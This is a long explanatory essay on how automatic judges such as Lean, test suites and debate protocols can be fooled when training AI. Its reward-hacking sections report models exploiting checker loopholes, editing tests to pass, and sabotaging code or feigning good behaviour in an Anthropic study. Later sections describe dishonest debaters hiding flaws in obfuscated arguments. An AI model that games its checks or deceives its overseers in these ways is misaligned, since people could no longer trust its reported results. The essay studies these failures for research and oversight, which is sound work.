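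A judge that checks only the final answer does not reward a model for explaining its answer. If the model's working is readable at first, it is because the model learned from text that people wrote for one another, and training can change this without any loss of reward. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only for correct answers, its solutions became largely unintelligible.

In Absolute Zero, the change was less clear. The solver's answers grew longer during training, especially in abduction, where it tries one input after another until the output fits. It also began to write step-by-step plans as comments between the lines of its programs, although nothing rewarded this. These plans may help the model get the program right as well as helping a reader follow it. Zhao and colleagues show examples but did not test whether people found the reasoning easier or harder to follow as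 training went on.

AlphaProof always writes its tactics in Lean, so a checker can verify every step however long it trains. The penalty on each tactic favours short proofs, but these are not necessarily clear, because a single powerful tactic may cover a long calculation that a person would want to see.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had the same problem on a larger scale with R1-Zero, a model it trained by checking its answers, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the successor, R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this slightly reduced accuracy.

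## When does a machine judge accept the wrong thing?

A model trained against Lean, Python or a set of tests learns whatever earns reward, including how to exploit any mistake it finds in the judge. Exact checkers like these aren't swayed by style, as learned verifiers can be, but they can still accept the wrong thing for three reasons. The checker may have a bug and accept an invalid proof. The proof may be valid, but the formal statement it proves may not match what people meant. Or the tests may cover only part of what a program should do.

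### Bugs in the proof checker

*The Equational Theories Project* (2025) calls a kernel bug a soundness bug if it allows people to prove false statements. People usually demonstrate such a bug by proving "False", a proposition that should have no proof. Every statement follows from False, so a kernel that accepts a proof of False will also accept a proof of any other statement.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that the halving and tripling in the *Absolute Zero* puzzle leads to 1 from every positive starting number. Nobody has disproved it, but Lean's kernel accepted the proof. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' explanation that the kernel failed to check one part of certain nested definitions, so an ill-formed expression there went unnoticed.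 Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because another part of Lean catches such expressions earlier. The developers had a fix an hour after they received a short proof of False.

An independent checker called nanoda had also accepted the disproof. It checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug that let that expression through. The current version already had a fix for the bug.

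AI models had a part in finding at least five soundness bugs that summer. GPT-5.6 Sol helped to find one that Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) fixed three days before Kumar's disproof appeared. (The Lean FRO is the organisation that develops Lean.) In September, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) fixed three more, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. The table shows how two other checkers handled proofs that exploited four of the five bugs:

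| Bug in Lean's kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| July: part of a definition goes unchecked | Rejects the proof, if up to date | Affected |
| September: a verdict depends on which comparisons came before | Rejects the proofs | Not reported |
| September: the kernel skips a safeguard for some expressions | Accepts the proof | Believed unaffected |
| September: a memory counter overflows | Unaffected | Not reported |

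Re-checking would have exposed all four, but only for users with up-to-date versions of both checkers. The July bug was also in lean4lean, because its developers had carried over that part of the official kernel's design. A second checker therefore helps most when its code is separate. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) recommends the latest nanoda to anyone who has to guard against malicious proofs.

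All of these bugs needed input built to trigger them, but a trained prover has also benefited from a simpler one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a tactic in older versions of Lean that could report success although the kernel had never checked the theorem. At least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. The software that counted successes did not confirm that the kernel had checked the proof. The kernel itself made no mistake. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to find and use any loophole that raises their reward.

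*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* includes a bet on whether models will learn to attack Lean's kernel itself. The bettor who thinks they will points out that it's unclear whether OpenAI's models were told to look for all the bugs they found. The phrase "AI adversarial testing" in Lean's release notes suggests that they were.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

To translate a claim into Lean, a person or a model chooses a type for each object, such as natural or real number, writes the assumptions and the conclusion, and leaves a placeholder for the proof. If the result compiles, the statement is well formed, but it may not mean the same thing as the original claim.

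Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an example in an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. In simplified form, the mistake went like this:

1. A sequence has period N if shifting it by N places leaves it unchanged. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, … has periods 3, 6, 9 and so on.
2. The problem was about the smallest period, so the Lean version assumed that no number smaller than N is a period.
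3. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and shifting a sequence by 0 places always leaves it unchanged. Every sequence therefore has period 0, which is smaller than any positive N.
4. The assumption can never be true. The theorem says what follows if it is, so any conclusion is provable, including the opposite of the intended one.

Excluding 0 in the second step fixes the statement. Otherwise, a prover can get full marks with a one-line proof and learn nothing about combinatorics.

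Other mistakes make a true theorem unprovable. Lean gives every arithmetic expression a value, so 2/0 is 0, and for natural numbers 2 − 3 is 0. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a theorem that any non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean gives a matrix without an inverse the zero matrix as its "inverse". The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the translation, but doesn't contain the identity.

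Zhang and colleagues measured how often such errors occur in translations of 227 statements from university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged it faithful. For the two newest translators, GPT-5.2 was the only judge.

| Translator | Compiled | Accepted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with Lean's error messages | 89.4% | 56.0% |
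| GPT-5.2 with error messages, search and a drafting model | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

With Lean's error messages, GPT-5.2 produced 149 more translations that compiled, but 67 of these failed the faithfulness test. The model revised its statements until Lean reported no errors, and Lean checks only form. Human reviewers then examined every translation that the two judges had rejected from the version with all the tools. They confirmed errors in 54 of that version's 198 compiled translations, or 27%.

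The newer models do much better than their acceptance rates suggest. A review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found that only 4 of the 54 rejected translations were actually wrong. In most of the other cases, GPT-5.2 had misjudged a faithful translation or the textbook statement was itself defective. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, so the true number of errors may be higher. The result also shows why checking gets harder as translators improve, since reviewers spend more of their time on false alarms. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones, 79% of its rejections are real errors when 30% of the translations are unfaithful, but only 8% are when 1% of the translations are unfaithful.

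Research mathematics is harder to translate than textbook exercises, even for experts. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the main theorems of 50 papers into Lean by hand over ten months and reviewed each translation. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search for mistakes, and the models found errors in 11 of the 50 translations. For seven other papers, the models found that the published theorem was false as written because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

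*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a large public collection of Lean statements, many of them open problems. An audit of 100 of these statements found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning without becoming easier, and four were impossible to prove. Only three were weaker than intended, an error that lets a prover succeed without doing the task. Browning and colleagues report that contributors had merged 511 corrections of mistranslated statements by 2 October 2026.

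A program can catch some errors in translating problems into Lean. If a problem has exactly one right answer and Lean accepts proofs for two different answers, the translation must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) used this test on 626 problems and flagged 1.8% of those that GPT-5.6 Sol had translated. The test misses any mistranslation that still has a single answer.

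Translation can also hide a mistake from the judge. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts found that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. It was instructed to preserve students' mistakes, but some mistakes kept the code from compiling and the system corrected them, so Lean checked the corrected steps instead of the ones the students had written.

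The intended statement is sometimes hard to determine. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved number 124 on a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count this as a mistranslation that nobody noticed until the AI found a trivial proof. In a discussion started by Nguyễn (2025), *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom gave a different account. Erdős had asked two versions of the question, and the Lean statement correctly expressed the easier one, from 1997. Bloom thought Erdős might have meant the harder version, published in 1996, and miswritten it. If so, the specification gap existed before anyone translated the problem into Lean.

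### Tests that sample the task

For most software, nobody writes a complete formal specification, and the judge is a set of tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual way of training coding models. The model gets a copy of a software project and a description of a problem, and is rewarded if the changed code passes tests the model can't see.

A program with 20 features has 190 pairs of features that could interact, and testing each feature alone covers none of them. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents tests of single features, then ran hidden tests that used the features together. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the code. *SpecBench* calls this gap reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. But an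 agent that tries and fails to make the features work together would show the same gap. Smaller models had larger gaps, which fits this explanation at least as well as reward hacking.

Other tests look for specific shortcuts, and the rates depend heavily on how tempting the shortcuts are:

- *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave models tasks with tools and found exploits in 0% of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 13.9% of runs by DeepSeek-R1-Zero.
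- *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as test data that overlapped with the training data. Across all models and tasks, 57.1% of the judges' verdicts were that the submitted solution used a shortcut. Changing the prompt to discourage this lowered the rate by only about six percentage points.

Neither figure measures how often models cheat in ordinary work. *BAITBENCH* also defines cheating narrowly. In one task, agents often read the answers to the test set and used them to choose between models, but the judges were told not to count this as cheating unless it affected the submitted solution.

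*Coding or Cheating?* found that some models recognised that they were in a test environment and went on exploiting it anyway.

Cheating on tests can affect how a model behaves elsewhere. Li and colleagues mention models that learned to cheat in faulty coding environments, for instance by editing tests to always pass, and then acted dishonestly in settings unrelated to coding. The main study is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to feign good behaviour, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage code when working as an agent, including the study's own code. Safety training on ordinary chat conversations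 made it behave well in chats, but not in agentic tasks.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With the last, which they call inoculation prompting, the model still cheated, but the bad behaviour no longer spread, apparently because the model had not learned to see itself as breaking rules. Inoculation therefore limits the damage from a bad test but doesn't improve the test. The researchers gave the model the knowledge of how to cheat, so the study doesn't show how often this would happen by itself.

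### Proofs about the physical world

Machine judges could in principle check systems that act in the physical world, such as vehicles and power grids. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier requires a proof that, according to the world model, the system will meet the specification.

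Suppose an AI system drives a car at 20 metres per second. The specification requires that the car never hit the vehicle in front, and in the world model the brakes always slow the car by at least 6 metres per second every second. The car then needs at most 20²/(2 × 6), or about 33 metres, to stop. If the AI always keeps a gap of 40 metres, the verifier can prove that the car will never hit even a stationary vehicle (ignoring reaction time). But on an icy road the brakes may slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 100 metres to stop. The car can then crash even though the proof is valid, because the world model is wrong about the brakes.

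The main objection to the proposal is that a proof of safety covers only a mathematical model, and an attacker can use whatever the model leaves out. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) makes this objection for computer programs. If a program is unsafe, some input leads to a violation after some number of steps, and running the program that far would prove it. A consistent system of logic therefore can't also prove that the program is safe. But this guarantee applies only to the model of how the program runs.

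*Algebraic World Model* (2026) tested which errors a proof checker can detect when an AI system builds the world model itself, in this case a model of a game. The researchers planted errors at several points. Their Lean-based procedure rejected all 12 invalid proofs and caught all three mismatches between the Python and Lean versions of the model. An additional audit flagged all six theorems that held only because their assumptions were impossible. The procedure found none of the errors in the model's rules, and it missed theorems about the wrong goal. Someone has to compare the model with the game to find those.

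A similar gap appeared in real software. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a Lean-verified compression library with 105 million generated inputs. The verified code had no memory errors. The bugs were in an unverified file parser and in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program depends on.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds only relative to the model, but reply that the model can be cautious instead of exact. If it allows for any braking strength from 2 to 8, the proof covers ice as well, but the car must keep a gap of more than 100 metres or drive more slowly. Engineers can also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a simple, safe fallback when measurements contradict the model. These methods answer the objection for dangers that somebody thought to include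 or measure. However, they make the system more conservative, and even a cautious model is hard to write when the surroundings include people.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the idea, first under Dalrymple and now under Nora Ammann. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, recalls that the programme originally aimed to demonstrate the economic value of advanced AI in safety-critical fields. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that it has since moved away from the machine-learning work it first planned and now concentrates on a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance. The first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. Engineers can describe code and circuits far more precisely than traffic or a patient's body, so models should match reality more closely in those fields.

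### Who has to approve the specification?

Kevin Buzzard's first reaction to the proof of Erdős problem 124 was that someone who cared about these problems had to confirm that the Lean statement was right. Wherever a machine judge gives the verdict, someone who knows what the claim was supposed to mean needs to read the statement.

Reading only the statement can save a lot of work. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an OpenAI release in which a reader checking the translation has to read 12 formal statements, and any new definitions they use, instead of 249 pages. The release listed its review status as "agent-reviewed", so AI agents had done the reviewing so far.

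AI reviewers are useful, as the 11 mistakes in the *Annals* translations show, but they can't be the only reviewers. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false statements that passed several rounds of checking by the AI trying to prove them. The AI kept failing and proposed ever larger rewrites of the proof, until a person constructed counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and reread it whenever a proof stays stuck. *Formal Conjectures* requires a human reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Its maintainers also run AI provers on the collection, and most of the resulting proofs and disproofs reveal faulty statements.

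For software, the reviewer has to know what users need, including requirements that nobody has written down. For physical systems, ARIA planned for AI assistants to help people write and review world models and safety specifications. This work probably has to be divided. An engineer can judge whether a deceleration of 2 m/s² is realistic for braking on ice, but the people who use the road should decide how much slower traffic should move in exchange for a stronger guarantee.

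## Can a dishonest prover hide a flaw that nobody can find?

Even with the right statement and a bug-free judge, a debate can end in the wrong verdict if the honest debater can't find the flaw in a dishonest argument. Bob won the prime-counting debate because he always knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted. But in an obfuscated argument, neither debater can feasibly locate the flaw, even if both know there is one.

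### How the problem arose

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they were unlikely to solve the problems alone. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop each one. For example, when debaters were evasive, the researchers made them state explicit claims and continue the debate on one of those claims.

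Barnes and Christiano found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could repeatedly split a wrong answer into sub-claims that all sounded reasonable, hiding the mistake somewhere in a large tree. The honest debater knew the answer was wrong but saw no quicker way to find the mistake than to check every sub-claim. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such a tree for every physics problem they had studied, though they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

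Their simplest example concerns factoring. A quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding a factor. If 221 were prime, dividing 2^220 by 221 would leave a remainder of 1, by Fermat's little theorem. The remainder is 16, so 221 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 13 and 17.

Barnes and Christiano used the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime because it has no factor between 2 and some number X, and none between X and its square root. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that one of these two claims is false. But if he could tell which one for every X, he could factor the number. If he picks one of the two ranges at random in each round, his chance of ending at a factor is about 1 in 10^308.

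Bob knows the answer is wrong because of a test that does not involve Alice's ranges. Similarly, a physics expert may recognise a wrong answer from long experience without knowing which of an opponent's sub-claims is false.

Alice can make the same complaint about Bob, saying that his proof that the test works must contain an error that she can't find. Any step the judge checks in Bob's proof will be correct, and so will almost any step in Alice's argument. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this would work in the factoring case, because Bob could explain that an error in his short proof would be much easier to find than a factor. But in the physics debates, the honest arguments were also long. Two honest trees already had about 30 sub-claims each when they were less than half expanded, and the largest disagreement over a final claim was whether it was certain or 96% likely.

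They also give a recipe in pure logic for spreading a flaw as thinly as one likes. Suppose F is false and Alice has to defend it:

1. She picks a statement A that both debaters think is as likely true as false. She claims "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and finding out which means settling A.
2. She picks another such statement, B, and supports "A" with "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". If A is false, exactly one of these is false, depending on B. If A is true, both are true.
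3. She supports "if A, then F" in the same way with a third statement, C. Exactly one of the four claims is now false.

After 20 rounds she has about a million claims, only one of which is false. To find it, Bob would have to judge 20 statements correctly in a row, with a 50% chance of getting each one right.

The theorem that debate can answer every question in PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater is limited to polynomial time, one can trust debate only for questions in MA. In this class, as in NP, a prover sends a single certificate, but the judge may use randomness to check it.

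### What changes when the judge is a machine

If Alice has to submit a complete formal proof, she has nowhere to hide a flaw. A proof checker goes through every step and doesn't need Bob to tell it where to look. As long as the rules are sound, no arrangement of sub-claims gives a formal proof that RSA-2048 is prime, whereas Bob can prove that it isn't by formalising his test. Barnes and Christiano made a similar point: anyone who can afford to check enough steps can have both debaters write out their whole arguments and run a checker over them. (Their checker was to be a model trained to imitate a person.)

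The argument must then be short enough to write out, though it can still be very long. An honest prover gets no credit for a true claim that it can't prove at a manageable length.

The problem returns when the tree is too large to write out, even with an exact checker. The factoring debate already has an exact checker, because its last question is whether one number divides another, and a program can answer that without error. But the program tests only the number the debaters lead it to, and Bob will almost certainly lead it to the wrong one.

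*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why developers would want to use such trees anyway. An AI system may have learned shortcuts that settle a question in far fewer steps than a judge needs. Suppose it takes 1,000 steps, and a judge can check each one only by breaking it into 1,000 smaller steps, so the full argument has a million. In a recursive debate, Alice would write out her 1,000 steps, Bob would name a false one, and she would expand only that one, for a total of 2,000. If Bob can't tell which step is false, the debate loses this reduction in steps.

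The post considers letting Bob test Alice with questions whose answers he has planted. For instance, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. She can't work this out, so if she gives a confident wrong answer, he can expose her. But Bob can't plant answers to every kind of hard question. For example, planting an input whose hash begins with a long run of zeros is as hard as finding one. A fresh copy of Alice could also admit that it doesn't know, and the researchers had no satisfactory rule for when that should count against her.

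A learned verifier can accept a flawed solution even if Bob finds the flaw, because it may not understand his objection. It also has to distinguish an honest claim that there is a mistake somewhere from an invented one. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, Bob pointed out specific mistakes when they existed, but he also wrote in capitals and insisted that Alice's solution had a catastrophic flaw. The researchers suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will expose its weaknesses, however intelligent it is.

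A learned verifier might have one advantage over a proof checker, although this is speculation. Experts in the physics debates sometimes found an approach suspicious but couldn't justify this to a judge. A model trained on many arguments with hidden flaws might similarly learn to give suspicious arguments low scores, even when it can't identify the flaw. But a prover trained against that model would be rewarded for writing in whatever style the model scores highly.

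### Estimating instead of searching

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a game in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice is the prover, and Bob is an estimator who only states probabilities. In July 2026 the researchers corrected an error in their main theorem, which came from the way they had defined stability. In the corrected version, a debate goes as follows:

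1. Alice answers the question. Bob states how likely he thinks each answer is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. A random draw from these probabilities decides whether the claim holds.
4. Alice gains if the draw differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
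5. Alice picks one sub-claim to continue with. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise each round, so if Alice is honest and exposes a lie late in the debate, she recovers everything she lost earlier.

Suppose Alice splits the possible factors of RSA-2048 into four ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one does, but not which. He therefore gives each range a 75% chance of being free of factors, and a 0% chance that all four are. This agrees with his earlier view that Alice's claim is false, so she can't catch him in an inconsistency. If she picks a range and says that 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 one time out of four, so on average she gains nothing.

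If Alice did know something about where the factor was, she could exploit it unless Bob knew it too. The theory therefore lets Bob consult Alice's strategy while he computes his probabilities. In training, Alice and Bob would be the same model or very similar ones. Irving has said that the method fails without some assurance that Bob knows what Alice knows.

A dishonest Bob can exploit the freedom to be vague. If a true claim rests on 100 sub-claims that must all hold, he can say the claim is false because exactly one of them is wrong, and give each a 99% chance of being true. He is off by only one percentage point on each, so Alice can gain very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. A step in an argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong when each sub-claim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The step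 with 100 sub-claims has ρ = 100. If a claim needs only a majority of studies to support it and two thirds do, ρ is 4.

For a debate with d levels of sub-claims, the theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness.** If Alice has a stable argument and can answer every sub-claim in it, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness.** For any strategy of Alice's, some Bob with not much more computing power can hold her average reward to P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions that she answers correctly.

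With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256. An Alice who is right 80% of the time earns at most 0.8/256, plus η. So η has to be smaller than the difference between 1/256 and 0.8/256, and the computation Bob's strategy needs grows with 1/η². It also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per step, because Bob has to give a probability for every combination. That factor is 4,096 for four sub-claims and over a billion for ten.

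If a true claim has no stable argument, the honest prover may lose, but a dishonest one still can't benefit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that debate needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. However, their soundness result holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about any particular one. The result also shows only that a good Bob exists. The proof constructs him by gradient descent, using the true answers at every step, and nobody has those answers in the cases where debate is needed.

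In a comment on the researchers' summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think the result should be a "substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions. A protocol can always be made safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to do this and still accept honest arguments that look similar. Nobody knows how many true claims have stable arguments. Barnes also noted that proofs in which every step must be correct don't meet the stability condition. The corrected definition allows them, but only with a value of ρ so high that the protocol saves nothing.

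Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that they haven't shown whether most questions have stable arguments. But they proved that a stable argument exists when enough independent pieces of evidence support a claim. A judge would still need a reason to believe that the evidence is independent. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

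Barnes's objection matters less when the judge is an exact checker. Formal proofs are usually very unstable, but a proof checker can verify them without any debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean proofs for mathematical sub-claims and prover–estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. This combination would not cover long, delicate arguments that nobody can formalise.

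### Sampling from an argument

Li and colleagues' 2026 protocol covers the same class of stable arguments but doesn't use Bob's probabilities. Bob either picks one of Alice's sub-claims at random to debate further or objects that her argument is too sensitive to errors. In the 99-paper example, if Alice lists 66 papers and the claim is false, at least 17 of them don't belong on her list, so a random pick has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding one.

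If Alice lists only 50, Bob would have to check all of them to be sure of finding a bad one, so he objects instead. She loses if the argument's sensitivity exceeds a limit set in advance.

Li and colleagues measure this by fractional block sensitivity, which equals ρ. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has total weight at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ, and Bob picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. In the example, any set of errors that overturns the majority includes at least 17 listed papers, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. When some sub-claims matter more than others, the weights differ.

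At each level, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of moving from a false claim to a false sub-claim. Over d levels, one debate exposes a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so the number of debates Bob needs is proportional to ρ^d. The table assumes three levels with 99 sub-claims at each step, so the full tree has 970,299 final claims.

| Sub-claims Alice says are true | ρ | Minimum chance that one debate exposes a lie | Debates for a 99% chance |
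|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2.0 | 1 in 8 | 34 |
| 66 | 3.9 | 1 in 59 | 268 |
| 55 | 9.2 | 1 in 770 | 3,545 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 576,000 |

With 66 true sub-claims, 268 short debates replace nearly a million checks. With 50, repeated debates save little.

The number of levels, d, also matters. If Alice halves the range of possible factors at each level, ρ is only 2, but over 1,024 levels ρ^d is 2^1024. Li and colleagues therefore expect d to grow only with the logarithm of the question's length.

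This protocol improves on prover–estimator debate in two ways. It works for each individual question, not just on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does, which should make training easier. In prover–estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's.

No protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. Li and colleagues prove that if every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, Bob and the judge together must ask at least (1 − 2δ)ρ^d questions to be right with probability 1 − δ. This holds even if they can see the whole tree and Bob is honest. If they ask fewer, then however they spread their questions over the final claims, some set of claims would overturn the conclusion if false but is unlikely to be checked. The argument resembles the one about the imagined lawyer who approves the bad clause. The bound counts Bob's questions as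 well as the judge's because doubly-efficient debate can reduce the judge's share to one question, but only if the debaters go through the entire tree.

### Does a judge with open code escape the limit?

The lower bound treats the source of the judgements as a black box. This seems right for people, since Li and colleagues think that getting around the bound would require "read[ing] the code" of human judgement. They also point out that single-prover proofs can do far more when the code is available. One might infer that a machine judge with open code can escape the bound, but they do not show this.

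This inference rests on how the bound is proved, which is by comparing two black boxes that differ only on a few claims. If a published program decides the final claims, its code fixes every answer, so the judge can't confuse it with a second box. Alice could then use a single-prover method, such as a SNARK, to prove that the whole tree gives the result she claims. The judge could check that proof with far less work than ρ^d, however sensitive the argument was. Without open code, the single-prover proofs by Chen and colleagues need either a robust computation or an oracle with algebraic structure.

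However, Alice would generally have to evaluate the whole tree to produce the proof. This is easy with 970,299 final claims but impossible with 10^308 possible factors. Open code therefore helps when a tree is too large for the judge but not for the prover. When a tree is too large for both, the judge can still reject an argument without a proof, but an honest prover who knows the answer in some other way cannot show it.

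The weights of a small trained model can be open too, and a prover could in principle prove how the model would score every final claim. But those scores may not match what is true. A dishonest prover could also use the weights to search for false claims that the model accepts.

### A first attempt at training

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first complete attempt to train language models in prover–estimator debate. Alice and Bob began as separate copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and debated whether an answer to a question about a long passage was correct. A stronger language model acted as the oracle, checking each final claim several times and taking the majority verdict.

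Bob trained in every round, for up to 100 rounds, to bring his probabilities closer to the oracle's verdicts. Alice trained every fifth round, with rewards for exposing Bob's errors and for arguments that led to correct answers. Neither made clear progress. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, while Alice's average reward was mostly negative and her behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds.

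In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob's probabilities stayed near 50%. Guan and Hou say their agents fell into degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses. The measurements better fit the simpler explanation that Alice hardly learned anything, including how to exploit Bob.

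Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, because incentives that work in theory may not give a model a usable training signal. That may be true, but their experiment can't rule out small models, noisy verdicts and short training as the cause. Their game also differed from the one in the theorem, because Bob learned from the oracle's labels instead of the theorem's rewards, and nothing ensured that Alice's arguments were stable.

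The failure shows that this recipe doesn't work with models of this size. It is weak evidence about larger models, since Kenton and colleagues did get a much stronger model to improve through debate, after cutting the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. But their debates had a single critique and sometimes a reply, with no probabilities or tree of sub-claims, so they don't show that prover–estimator debate would work at a larger scale.

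Neither experiment tested whether a prover can use an obfuscated argument without being caught. Guan and Hou used shallow trees and no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. They next plan to use final claims that a program can check exactly, so that noise from the oracle no longer obscures the training signal. They plan to test arguments with hidden flaws only once training is stable.

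## Can heuristic arguments serve as evidence where no proof exists?

Suppose a company claims that its coding agent deletes a user's files without permission in fewer than one task in a billion. A million test tasks without a failure would only suggest a rate below about three in a million. A formal proof would have to cover every possible task, and nobody knows how to write one for a large network. A debate may also fail if neither side can locate the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Yet people can still give reasons for the claim, such as that the agent deletes files only when several separate safeguards fail at once.

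Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), all at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), asked in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* whether a program could weigh reasons of this kind. A heuristic argument, in their sense, is a structured, machine-readable case for an estimate. It falls short of proof, and further arguments can change the estimate. A heuristic estimator is a program G that takes a precisely defined quantity Y and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns an estimate, G(Y | π₁, …, πₙ).

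### The presumption of independence

Suppose the agent deletes files only if it misreads an instruction and a filter also fails to stop it, and each failure happens in 10% of tasks. Without information about how the failures are related, the estimator treats them as independent and multiplies: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Someone then submits an argument that both failures tend to happen with long instructions and that their covariance, the amount by which their joint probability exceeds the product of their separate probabilities, is 0.02. The estimate rises to 0.03, though another argument might lower it again.

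A proof checker's acceptance, by contrast, is final. Without a valid proof, the claim stays undecided, whereas a heuristic estimator always returns a number, even before anyone has submitted an argument.

The 78,498 primes below a million show how well the presumption of independence can work and how badly it can fail. A random number in this range has a 7.85% chance of being prime. If x being prime had no bearing on whether x + 2 is prime, there would be about 6,160 pairs of primes that differ by 2, like 11 and 13. But when x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by other primes partly offsets this. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 32%, to roughly 8,140, close to the true number of 8,169.

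For pairs of primes that differ by 1, assuming independence again gives an estimate of about 6,160. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Nothing in the original estimate indicated this error. Christiano, Neyman and Xu stress that an estimator's probabilities account only for chance, not for the possibility that everyone has overlooked a connection. This seriously limits their use in safety claims, because an estimate of one in a billion doesn't measure how likely the reasoning behind it is to be incomplete.

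### What an estimator has to satisfy

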